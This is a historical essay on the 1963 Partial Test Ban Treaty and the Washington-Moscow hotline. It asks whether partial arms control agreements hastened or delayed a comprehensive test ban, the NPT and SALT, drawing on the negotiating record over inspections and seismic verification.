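# Partial arms control agreements as stepping stones or safety valves

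## The 1963 agreements and the two readings of them

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but they went on testing underground. This makes the treaty a partial agreement, one whose parties limit part of a dangerous activity and knowingly allow the rest. A few weeks earlier, on 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had made a smaller agreement, which limited no weapons, to set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow.

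Historians, officials and campaigners still disagree about how these agreements affected the chances of deeper limits, meaning later restrictions on what the agreements had left open, such as underground tests or the number of weapons. The stepping-stone reading is that a partial agreement makes deeper limits more likely or brings them sooner, while the safety-valve reading is that it relieves the pressure for deeper limits and so delays or prevents them.

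### From fallout to SALT

The demand for a test ban grew out of concern about fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions in the open air. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific had about twice its expected yield and showered debris on the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, became the first statesman to propose a halt to tests (Waldegrave 1988, *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*). Protest groups formed in the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany. The largest American group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE).

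From late 1958 the three nuclear powers suspended their tests while their diplomats in Geneva negotiated a comprehensive test ban, which would cover all nuclear test explosions, including those underground. The talks stalled over verification (checking that parties keep an agreement), especially inspections inside the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed. In 1962 the four nuclear powers, which by then included France, set off a record 178 nuclear explosions, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

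In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. Afterwards, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to lower the tension. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, carried messages between them. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced talks in Moscow. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that their stated aim was still a comprehensive ban. Three weeks later Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The negotiators met on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

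Two larger agreements came in the following decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons forgo them and all parties promise to negotiate on disarmament. On the day it opened, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would soon discuss their own strategic weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed these Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. The first SALT agreements, in 1972, limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers.

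Limits on underground tests came more slowly. In treaties of 1974 and 1976, the superpowers agreed to cap these tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Diplomats completed a comprehensive test ban only in 1996, and it has never entered into force.

### What the treaty banned, allowed and promised

The treaty's text, which the nonprofit NTI reproduces as *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), has five articles. Article I forbids any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It also forbids an explosion anywhere else if it spreads radioactive debris outside the territory of the state responsible. A party may not help or encourage another country to carry out such an explosion. The treaty has no expiry date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put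 its supreme interests at risk.

The treaty let states test underground as often as they liked and at any yield, so long as they contained the radioactive debris. It also let them build, stockpile and deploy nuclear weapons without limit. It set up no inspections or monitoring body, because each side could detect the forbidden kinds of test with its own instruments.

The parties promised to seek a ban on underground tests but did not adopt one. In the preamble they seek "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and say they are determined to keep negotiating to that end. Article I repeats this aim and provides that its clause on debris must not stand in the way of a later treaty that also bans underground tests. But the text contains no deadline, no schedule of talks and no consequence for a party that lets the matter drop. One third of the parties can demand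 a conference to amend the treaty, and a majority can then vote to extend it, but that majority must include all three original parties. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain therefore each kept a veto over any attempt to make the ban complete by amendment.

### The treaty as a first step

Kennedy presented the stepping-stone reading to the American public on 26 July 1963, the day after the negotiators finished. His televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* named four benefits: the treaty could reduce tension and lead to wider agreement, free the world from fallout, help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and leave the United States safer than unrestricted testing would. He called it "an important first step" and, on the spread of weapons, an "opening wedge". The heads of the three delegations in Moscow had also called it an important first step in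 their joint communiqué, archived by The American Presidency Project.

The speech is more guarded than its most famous line. Kennedy said the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of weapons or restrict their use in war, and that nobody could predict what further agreements, "if any", might be built on it. He said that if both sides gained "confidence and experience in peaceful collaboration", more agreements could follow, and the treaty might later cover other kinds of test.

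William Waldegrave, a minister at the British Foreign Office, made a fuller version of the case for the treaty's 25th anniversary. He conceded that the treaty had done very little to stop its nuclear parties from developing new warheads, and that critics called it "little more than a clean air act". He answered that clean air matters, and that the treaty's main value was political anyway. He argued that, after eighteen years of successive crises, two enemies had shown that they could make an agreement on nuclear weapons and keep it. Their officials had also learned the technical and political work of arms control. Intensive work on the spread of weapons followed, leading to the NPT, then SALT, then a series of European settlements. On this account, the treaty's military content hardly matters, because the treaty made later agreements possible by changing the relationship between the two sides.

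Waldegrave had a stake in the argument, since he was also explaining why his government opposed a proposal to convert the treaty into a comprehensive ban through an amendment conference. He wrote that Britain would need underground tests for the foreseeable future and that progress had to come step by step. People who see partial agreements as stepping stones can accept that as realism, but sceptics will notice that a quarter of a century after the treaty, a minister was using the case for small steps to oppose the comprehensive ban that its preamble had promised.

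### The treaty as a safety valve

On the opposing view, people had taken to the streets because of fallout. Nuclear arsenals were hard to see, but fallout was in the rain and in children's milk, which made the danger part of daily life. By moving the explosions underground, the three governments removed what most frightened voters about the arms race while keeping what mattered most to the weapons laboratories.

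The historian Paul Boyer made this argument most thoroughly. His *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) described how American activism, journalism and fiction about nuclear weapons dwindled after September 1963 while research and deployment continued rapidly. In his view, the treaties of the period conveyed "the appearance of progress". He quoted the physicist Bernard Feld, who granted in 1975 that the test ban might have been an ecological blessing but called it "an arms-control disaster". The Swedish disarmament specialist Alva Myrdal went further. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she accused the superpowers of deliberately adopting half-measures that created an illusion of progress while keeping the competition going.

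William Burr and Hector Montford reached the same judgement, in drier terms, from declassified documents they edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), they considered the treaty a public health success but also saw a "deeper failure" to get the comprehensive ban. They concluded that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals "by making underground nuclear tests a routine event".

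This also has an institutional side, which does not depend on the public mood. To win the support of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the laboratories. He said as much publicly in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 8 August 1963, where he expressed the hope of "further measures" and, a few paragraphs later, assured senators that the treaty "does not halt American nuclear progress". The bargain that got the partial ban through the Senate therefore strengthened underground testing, which a comprehensive ban would have had to end.

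Later governments took some care to keep nuclear testing out of public attention. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and dust across borders, which could have revived public alarm about fallout. A State Department document in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between the superpowers not to publicise these leaks, partly to avoid criticism of nuclear testing in general.

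### Why both readings can be true

Several experts on the treaty accept both readings. Kimball and Boese, writing for the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, treat it as a first step and a precedent for later treaties, but also write that its success "unexpectedly tempered public pressure and governmental action toward a comprehensive test ban". The historian Lawrence Wittner, in a 2023 article for Foreign Policy In Focus, grants that popular pressure to halt testing declined once fallout had gone. He still calls the treaty a turning point because it showed that nuclear arms control was feasible, "and so a host of treaties followed".

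Both readings can be right if they apply to different deeper limits. The treaty could have raised trust between the two governments while lowering the urgency their citizens felt. It would then have helped a limit that depended mainly on trust, as the NPT perhaps did, and hurt one that depended on public pressure strong enough to overrule generals and weapons scientists, as a comprehensive test ban perhaps did. But the treaty could not, on balance, have both hastened and delayed the same limit. Either one effect outweighed the other, or neither mattered much.

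The net effect of a partial agreement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Much of the writing on 1963 skips this comparison and relies on the order of events. The test ban of 1963 preceded the NPT in 1968 and SALT in 1972, but this doesn't show that it led to them, because a common cause could have produced the same order. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, trace the thaw of 1963 to an approaching nuclear stalemate and to quarrels inside both alliances. If those conditions drove the superpowers towards all three agreements, the easiest one would have come first, and the others might have followed without it.

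The safety-valve reading has the same weakness. Protest shrank after the treaty, but also after the Cuban crisis had passed without war. Boyer himself lists other causes of the apathy, including enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power and a strategic debate too arcane for outsiders to follow. In an interview with Studio C Chicago, he said that the treaties gave millions of Americans the sense that the issue was "under control", and that Vietnam and Watergate had also drawn attention away from it.

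### Four questions that evidence can answer

The dispute becomes more tractable in pieces.

**Was a deeper agreement available in 1963?** If Khrushchev would have signed a comprehensive ban on terms the US Senate could accept, the partial treaty gave up a great deal. If no such deal existed, the realistic alternative that summer was more testing in the open air, and the safety-valve reading has to rest on chances lost in later years. The size of the loss also depends on when a total ban could have been reached. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* suggests that an early total ban could have prevented the hydrogen bomb and warheads small enough to fit several on one missile. By 1963 it was too late to prevent the hydrogen bomb, but a ban might still have prevented the small warheads. These mattered a great deal because the 1972 freeze limited launchers but not the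 warheads on them.

Dates alone cannot show whether the 1963 agreements caused the later ones. Better evidence would be that negotiators reused the text, contacts or habits of 1963, or that leaders acted because the first treaty had held. There is a slight link in the NPT's preamble, reproduced on the website Lewik, which recalls the 1963 pledge to seek an end to all tests. But a citation is weak evidence of a cause, and Kennedy's fear of more nuclear states was already a motive for the test ban, so the ban did not create it. The answer also depends on which later agreements one counts. The 1963 treaty did not end underground testing, and the National Security Archive finds no serious American attempt to revive the comprehensive ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977.

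The safety-valve reading holds only if the treaty reduced public pressure and the loss of that pressure set back arms control. The second condition gets less attention than it should. The NPT and the first SALT agreements both date from the years that Boyer describes as apathetic, so governments could reach some deeper limits without a mass movement behind them. Boyer would reply that governments choose limits of this sort when nobody is pushing them, and he points out that SALT did not restrict the growing power and sophistication of the weapons. The dates are also a problem for Wittner, who credits popular pressure for the treaties that followed 1963 but says that the 1963 treaty reduced that pressure.

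Kennedy told the Senate that the test ban treaty "will inhibit, though it does not prohibit, the nuclear arms race". This claim can be checked against counts of tests and warheads, but a rising count does not refute it if the count would have risen faster without the treaty. On warhead design, the two readings differ less than the labels "stepping stone" and "safety valve" suggest. Waldegrave, who defends the treaty, and Kimball and Boese, who lament its limits, agree that it did little to hold back the development of new weapons.

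## What the negotiating record shows about a comprehensive ban

Declassified American documents show fairly clearly how close the three governments came to a comprehensive test ban between 1958 and 1963. Khrushchev's reasoning is harder to follow, because we know it mostly from his letters, his memoirs and the notes of Western diplomats.

### The experts' network and the wrong earthquake count

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the Western powers did the same. President Dwight Eisenhower replied that scientists should first study how to police a ban. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the talks, Soviet officials saw the scientists' meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

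The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The experts soon agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were much harder to identify, because a well-contained explosion can be detected only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from only one such nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the year before. They had one accepted way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its first wave should lift the ground at every distant station, while an earthquake should make the ground drop at some of them.

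The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts worldwide. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a network of 170 control posts on this model. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events the posts could not identify, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary.

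Eisenhower thought the result good enough to offer a one-year halt in testing, starting with the treaty negotiations on 31 October 1958. In the last weeks before the halt, the United States carried out the Hardtack II series of underground tests. Air Force analysts concluded from these tests that small earthquakes resembling nuclear tests were far more common than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would reach its 90 per cent standard only at about 20 kilotons, not five.

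Burr and Montford explain that analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that secrecy around their work delayed the correction. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales show that by the early 1970s the accepted number was roughly zero.

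Part of the mistake was in converting seismic magnitude into explosive yield. Romney apparently used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. This formula converts a magnitude of 4.75 to about 19 kilotons. A later formula for the Nevada site, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, gives about 10 kilotons. For the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where explosions of a given size produce stronger signals, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y gives only 2.5 kilotons. American officials therefore believed that the Soviet Union could hide much larger tests than it could.

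A second worry was that a state might deliberately conceal a test. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The physics was sound, but the engineering would be very difficult, since a ten-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres. After a briefing on both problems in July 1959, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

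### Who first wanted the underground exemption

John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, wanted testing to continue. On 30 January 1959 he asked the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to change the American position and offer a ban on atmospheric tests that would allow underground testing until the parties had solved the verification problem. The physicist Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, had already asked in September 1958 for a partial ban that would exempt tests too small to detect.

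Dulles refused, saying that even if there was only one chance in a hundred that the Soviet Union would accept American terms for a comprehensive ban, public relations required the United States to stick to it. McCone's plan would let the Soviet side break off the talks and leave the Americans with all the blame. McCone backed down, but in March, with Dulles in hospital, he tried again. This time the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, objected that any permitted testing would give aspiring nuclear powers a loophole.

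On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower nevertheless proposed something close to McCone's plan, with Macmillan's support. The proposal would have banned atmospheric tests up to a height of 50 kilometres and left the rest to further negotiation. American officials had agreed to make this offer if the Soviet Union kept demanding a veto over inspections. Khrushchev rejected it, complaining that the United States would go on testing underground and in space. A month later, however, he softened his demand for a veto by suggesting that the parties fix a number of inspections in advance, so that nobody would have to vote on each one.

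This episode partly supports the safety-valve reading. The underground exemption appealed early on to people who wanted to protect weapons development, and Dulles saw that the United States could lose a chance, however small, of a comprehensive ban by proposing it. But Eisenhower's offer did not end the search for a wider agreement.

The exemption also had supporters with a different motive. In the summer of 1962, James Goodby, an American official who worked on the talks, drafted most of the text that became the Limited Test Ban Treaty. He recalled in an interview published by ADST, an American oral history organisation for diplomats, that he had become convinced early that year that a comprehensive ban was probably out of reach. He drafted two treaties, one comprehensive and one limited, and on 27 August the Western governments offered the Soviet Union either one, but it rejected both.

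### The near-agreement of spring 1960

The three governments came closest to a comprehensive ban in the spring of 1960. On 11 February the United States proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75, the level at which American officials thought they could police a ban. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that all parties also stopped smaller underground tests while their scientists did joint research on detection.

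McCone and the Pentagon opposed an unpoliced moratorium, but Eisenhower overruled them and agreed to one for a year. Two main points remained for the May summit in Paris: the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections, which Khrushchev would discuss only with the other leaders. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

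The documents support only a weaker version of the claim that the U-2 incident destroyed a comprehensive ban. American officials settled on their demand for about 20 inspections a year on 10 May, after the plane had come down. In July the Soviet Union offered three. The leaders might have compromised in Paris, but they would have started very far apart. The agreement would also have been comprehensive only while the moratorium lasted, and Eisenhower had said he could not bind his successor. Conservative Republicans in the Senate were insisting on an ironclad inspection system.

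The testing halt lasted sixteen months after the summit. Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing from the end of 1959, but he did not do so. The Soviet Union broke the halt on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preparatory research during the moratorium. American laboratories were not even allowed to buy cable during that time, in case this looked like preparation for a test.

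In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, together with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests and no inspections. In practice, this would have been a comprehensive ban that relied on trust. The United States and Britain refused it. When Khrushchev accepted a partial ban on 2 July 1963, he dropped the demand for an underground moratorium for the first time. The last concession that made the Limited Test Ban Treaty possible was therefore the Soviet Union's agreement to let underground tests continue.

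### Twenty inspections or three

Between these episodes, the governments argued over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. The table lists their positions.

| Period | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12 to 20, then an unstated lower number | None |
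| Winter 1962-63 | 8 to 10, with Kennedy ready to consider 6 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspection in principle, with no opening number | None |

American officials originally wanted to inspect about 20 per cent of the unidentified events above the threshold, which they put at some 20 inspections a year. They aimed to make cheating too risky, not to catch every violation. The number of inspections they sought fell partly because Project Vela, an American research programme on detection, cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

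Each leader then came to think that he had already made a concession and that the other should make the next one. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections in principle. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four a year would be enough. Dean denied it. Kennedy wrote in his reply, which the White House released as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. He called this a large reduction from the earlier 12 to 20 and said he had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move. Khrushchev answered on 7 January that inspection was unnecessary and that he had agreed to two or three only to get a treaty.

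Talks in New York that January failed to close the gap. Kennedy had authorised his chief negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet diplomats would not go above three. Goodby's account in the ADST interviews suggests that the number was only part of the problem. The Americans asked what an inspection would consist of, because they might have been able to accept fewer if inspectors had real freedom on the ground, but the Soviet side refused to discuss the question. The United States also wanted at least seven unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow only three.

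Khrushchev refused to accept more inspections mainly because he feared spying. He told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he would not add a single inspection, and that the Western scientists who wanted them were helping to bring spies into his country. He had some grounds for suspicion. Eisenhower had privately valued inspections as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and the Soviet security service had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to the West. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. A comprehensive ban had another drawback for him. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had advised Kennedy in 1962 that such a ban would probably favour the United States, because it was already ahead in smaller, high-yield weapons.

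American negotiators held out for inspections because they doubted that instruments alone could identify a test and because they had to consider whether the Senate would approve a treaty. Goodby recalled that most of his colleagues doubted they could go as low as three inspections, though five seemed possible.

When the negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, little was left to bargain over. The American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, raised a comprehensive ban first, as their instructions required. Khrushchev withdrew all his earlier concessions on inspection. When the envoys offered safeguards against espionage, he compared them to a cat promising not to eat the bacon. The American delegation had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviet hosts said that his counterparts were all out of town or unavailable. Within days the negotiators were working from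 the 1962 draft for a limited ban.

### What the Joint Chiefs would accept

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, would have opposed even an agreement on inspections. In April 1963 they told McNamara that they objected to any treaty "without a detection threshhold under which the United States might legally test" (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1963). They expected the Soviet Union to test secretly below the level instruments could detect, and they wanted the same freedom for the United States. More inspections could not fully meet this demand, because a treaty that permitted small tests would no longer be comprehensive.

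Kennedy's civilian advisers were divided too. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) contains notes that McCone, by then head of the CIA, took at a meeting of senior officials on 17 April. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the chiefs opposed the test ban. McNamara supported it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, seemed lukewarm and wondered whether the Soviet Union wanted a treaty at all. Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, gave no opinion on the ban itself but asked for five or six "peaceful" nuclear explosions a year for engineering projects. McCone replied that the government would have to choose between such explosions and a test ban.

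The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the limited ban too. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), dated 16 July, they judged it militarily disadvantageous and justifiable only by overriding non-military reasons, but less objectionable and less risky than a comprehensive ban. Kennedy feared their views would leak while Harriman was in Moscow. On a tape from 9 July, he worried about the Chiefs taking a stand "against even an atmospheric test ban" (made public by the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum in *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange on Nuclear Test Ban*, 2007).

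A month later the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, of 12 August 1963, gives four conditions for accepting a limited ban. The Soviet Union must not have a significant technical lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the military balance. Withdrawal must be simple. If the treaty does not fully meet the first two conditions, it must bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

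The Chiefs relied on the fourth condition. They thought that the United States would be unable to catch up in very high-yield weapons, but they accepted this because the treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension. They asked for four safeguards:

- a comprehensive, aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests;
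- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

The United States could have kept the last three safeguards under a comprehensive ban. In February 1963, before the White House turned to a limited treaty, the Atomic Energy Commission had already planned for strong laboratories and standby test facilities under a wider treaty. But a comprehensive ban would have prohibited the continued underground testing that the Chiefs asked for in the first safeguard.

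The Chiefs' most serious reservation was that the treaty would cause "euphoria" in the West and weaken its willingness to keep up its defences. Critics of the treaty who made the safety-valve argument also expected a small agreement to make people relax, but they feared a loss of support for disarmament rather than for military effort.

### The vote in the Senate

The safeguards mattered greatly in the Senate debate. Taylor testified that nobody had pressured the Chiefs, but that they supported the treaty only with adequate safeguards, Time reported. According to *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*, a press report from that August in Papers Past, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators that he would probably have recommended against the treaty if it had still been a proposal. He recommended ratification because the government had already signed it. The weapons laboratories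 were divided. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, while John Foster, who then ran Livermore, urged the Senate to reject it.

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, comfortably more than the 66 needed for the two-thirds majority that the US Constitution requires. It would have failed if fifteen of the 80 had changed sides. The treaty won that margin with the Chiefs' support and with terms that let the laboratories keep working. The Congressional Research Service, in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, judges that the safeguards were key to ratification. A comprehensive ban could not have included the most important of them.

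### Was a comprehensive ban attainable in 1963?

The best case for a missed chance is the winter of 1962-63, when Khrushchev would accept three inspections a year and Kennedy would privately accept five. That difference is very small compared with decades of underground testing, and it looks even smaller now that we know how badly American officials had underestimated their own instruments. On this view, Kennedy could have accepted three inspections, released the improved seismic data and appealed to a public that was frightened of fallout. The Chiefs might also have dropped their opposition, since they changed their position on the limited ban within a month, and Taylor had said in April that he did not intend to challenge decisions the president had already made.

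Besides the gap of two inspections, the parties had not agreed on what inspectors could do, how many unmanned stations to install or whether to allow peaceful explosions. Burr and Montford think these other problems would probably have prevented an agreement even if the parties had compromised on the number of inspections. It is also unclear whether Khrushchev would have kept to his offer of three, which he made in 1960, withdrew in 1961, revived in 1962 and withdrew again in Moscow.

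The Senate was a separate obstacle. Richards and Zavales conclude that even if the negotiators had found a number that the Soviet Union would accept, a comprehensive ban apparently lacked enough support in Congress. Kennedy also wanted more than a bare two-thirds majority, because he hoped the treaty would start a longer process. He won over the Chiefs in August by promising more underground tests, so their change of heart is weak evidence that he could have persuaded them to support a wider ban.

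Participants and close observers drew different lessons from the talks. John Trattner, who covered Geneva for Voice of America, told ADST that the Soviet Union had never intended to agree to an effective ban. That is probably too strong, given Khrushchev's concessions on the veto and on inspections. Bethe regretted the failure to get a comprehensive ban but welcomed the limited treaty as a useful first step. Seaborg was more troubled in retrospect. In his 1981 history of the negotiations, he wrote that Kennedy's support for the safeguards may have secured the Chiefs' testimony, but at "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". He regretted what Kennedy gave up for the partial treaty, which is compatible with thinking that no comprehensive one was on offer that summer.

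A comprehensive ban was probably out of reach in July 1963. The limited treaty more plausibly took the place of a stricter partial agreement. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for a threshold below which they could test, and in 1960 the Soviet Union had accepted one at seismic magnitude 4.75, though only with a moratorium on smaller tests. At the main Soviet site this would have meant a limit of about 2.5 kilotons, compared with the 150 kilotons the superpowers agreed on in 1974. In June and July 1963, American officials also discussed an annual quota of underground tests. But a threshold would have reopened the dispute over inspections, and Harriman and Hailsham concentrated on the limited treaty that Khrushchev had already said he would accept.

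The technical case against a comprehensive ban weakened soon afterwards. Seismologists found that underground explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size, which distinguished the two far better than the direction of the first wave. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. By then the United States had a standing commitment to test underground, and apart from a brief revival in the late 1970s, serious work on verifying a comprehensive ban did not resume until 1994. If the partial treaty displaced a comprehensive one, it most likely did so in those later years, when better instruments had removed much of the original excuse for excluding underground tests.

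## What the diplomatic record shows about the path to the NPT and SALT

If the agreements of 1963 led to the NPT and SALT, the diplomatic record should contain signs of it, such as officials copying the earlier terms, using a channel that the earlier talks had opened, or taking a risk because the other side had kept its word. There are such signs for the hotline's later history and for the NPT, but very few for SALT.

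### The hotline in use

In the memorandum of 20 June 1963 that created the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency", to keep it working at all times and to deliver each message promptly to the head of government. They chose teleprinters over telephones so that leaders would have a written text and time to translate it. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki carried the messages, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The memorandum did not define an emergency or require either government to send a message.

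The hotline had its first serious use in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged some twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson sent word that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. Israel accepted a ceasefire the same day. The hotline removed one possible misunderstanding but also carried a threat, and it is hard to say how much it contributed to the peaceful outcome.

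On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits to the hotline, one American and one Soviet, which accidents on the ground could not cut. A technical group attached to the SALT delegations worked out the details. The same day, the governments also signed an agreement to notify each other of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to use the hotline in urgent cases.

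The first hotline agreement clearly led to the second. The two sides had used the hotline in a crisis, found it useful and improved it. But the upgrade improved only communication, and neither side gave up any weapons. The SALT talks also supplied the negotiators and the occasion for the upgrade, so the hotline gained more from SALT than it contributed.

### Fear of new nuclear states

The United States and the Soviet Union were interested in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for a nonproliferation agreement. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, dates the first American and Soviet soundings to the spring of 1962. That August, according to Burr and Montford, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Soviet Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that their countries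 disagreed about which new nuclear states would be most dangerous, but would both be better off if there were none.

The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany, and the United States about China. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would put pressure on China or at least isolate it. He even told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a treaty which allowed underground tests could keep other countries from building weapons, but they thought the treaty was worth trying.

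China refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty and carried out its first nuclear test, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964. American officials had expected the test for months. McDonnell cites a position paper from that August warning that a Chinese explosion would press other governments to decide in favour of nuclear weapons, some for security and others for prestige. China was also very poor, which suggested that many countries could afford a bomb. In November Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to study proliferation. In January 1965 its members unanimously recommended that the United States push harder for a non-proliferation treaty and be ready to put strong pressure on countries including West Germany, India, Japan, Israel and Sweden.

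The Limited Test Ban Treaty may therefore have helped lead to the NPT partly because it was weak. It made a bomb more expensive for its parties to develop, but it could not stop a determined country outside it. After China tested a bomb in October 1964, the two superpowers had a stronger reason to seek a treaty on the weapons themselves. William Waldegrave gave a different explanation, arguing that the test ban made later agreements possible by showing that enemies could keep one.

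### The quarrel over West Germany

Despite their shared interest, the two sides did not reach an early agreement because they disagreed about what counted as spreading nuclear weapons. The United States was promoting the Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Its American supporters expected a share in the fleet to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. Soviet leaders thought it would bring West Germany closer to one. After Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, his successors declared the fleet incompatible with a non-proliferation treaty.

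McDonnell traces the settlement of this dispute through American documents. In October 1965 Dobrynin told Rusk that the planned fleet was the main obstacle to a treaty. His talk of preventing the "further spread" of nuclear weapons hinted that the Soviet Union might tolerate NATO's existing arrangements, under which the United States kept control of nuclear weapons in Europe that allied forces would use in a war. The next month NATO's defence ministers began to meet in what became the Nuclear Planning Group, where West Germany could discuss nuclear strategy without possessing nuclear weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, at first objected to this too. By June 1966 Dobrynin indicated that his government could accept consultation and the American weapons already in West Germany, but not a jointly owned force.

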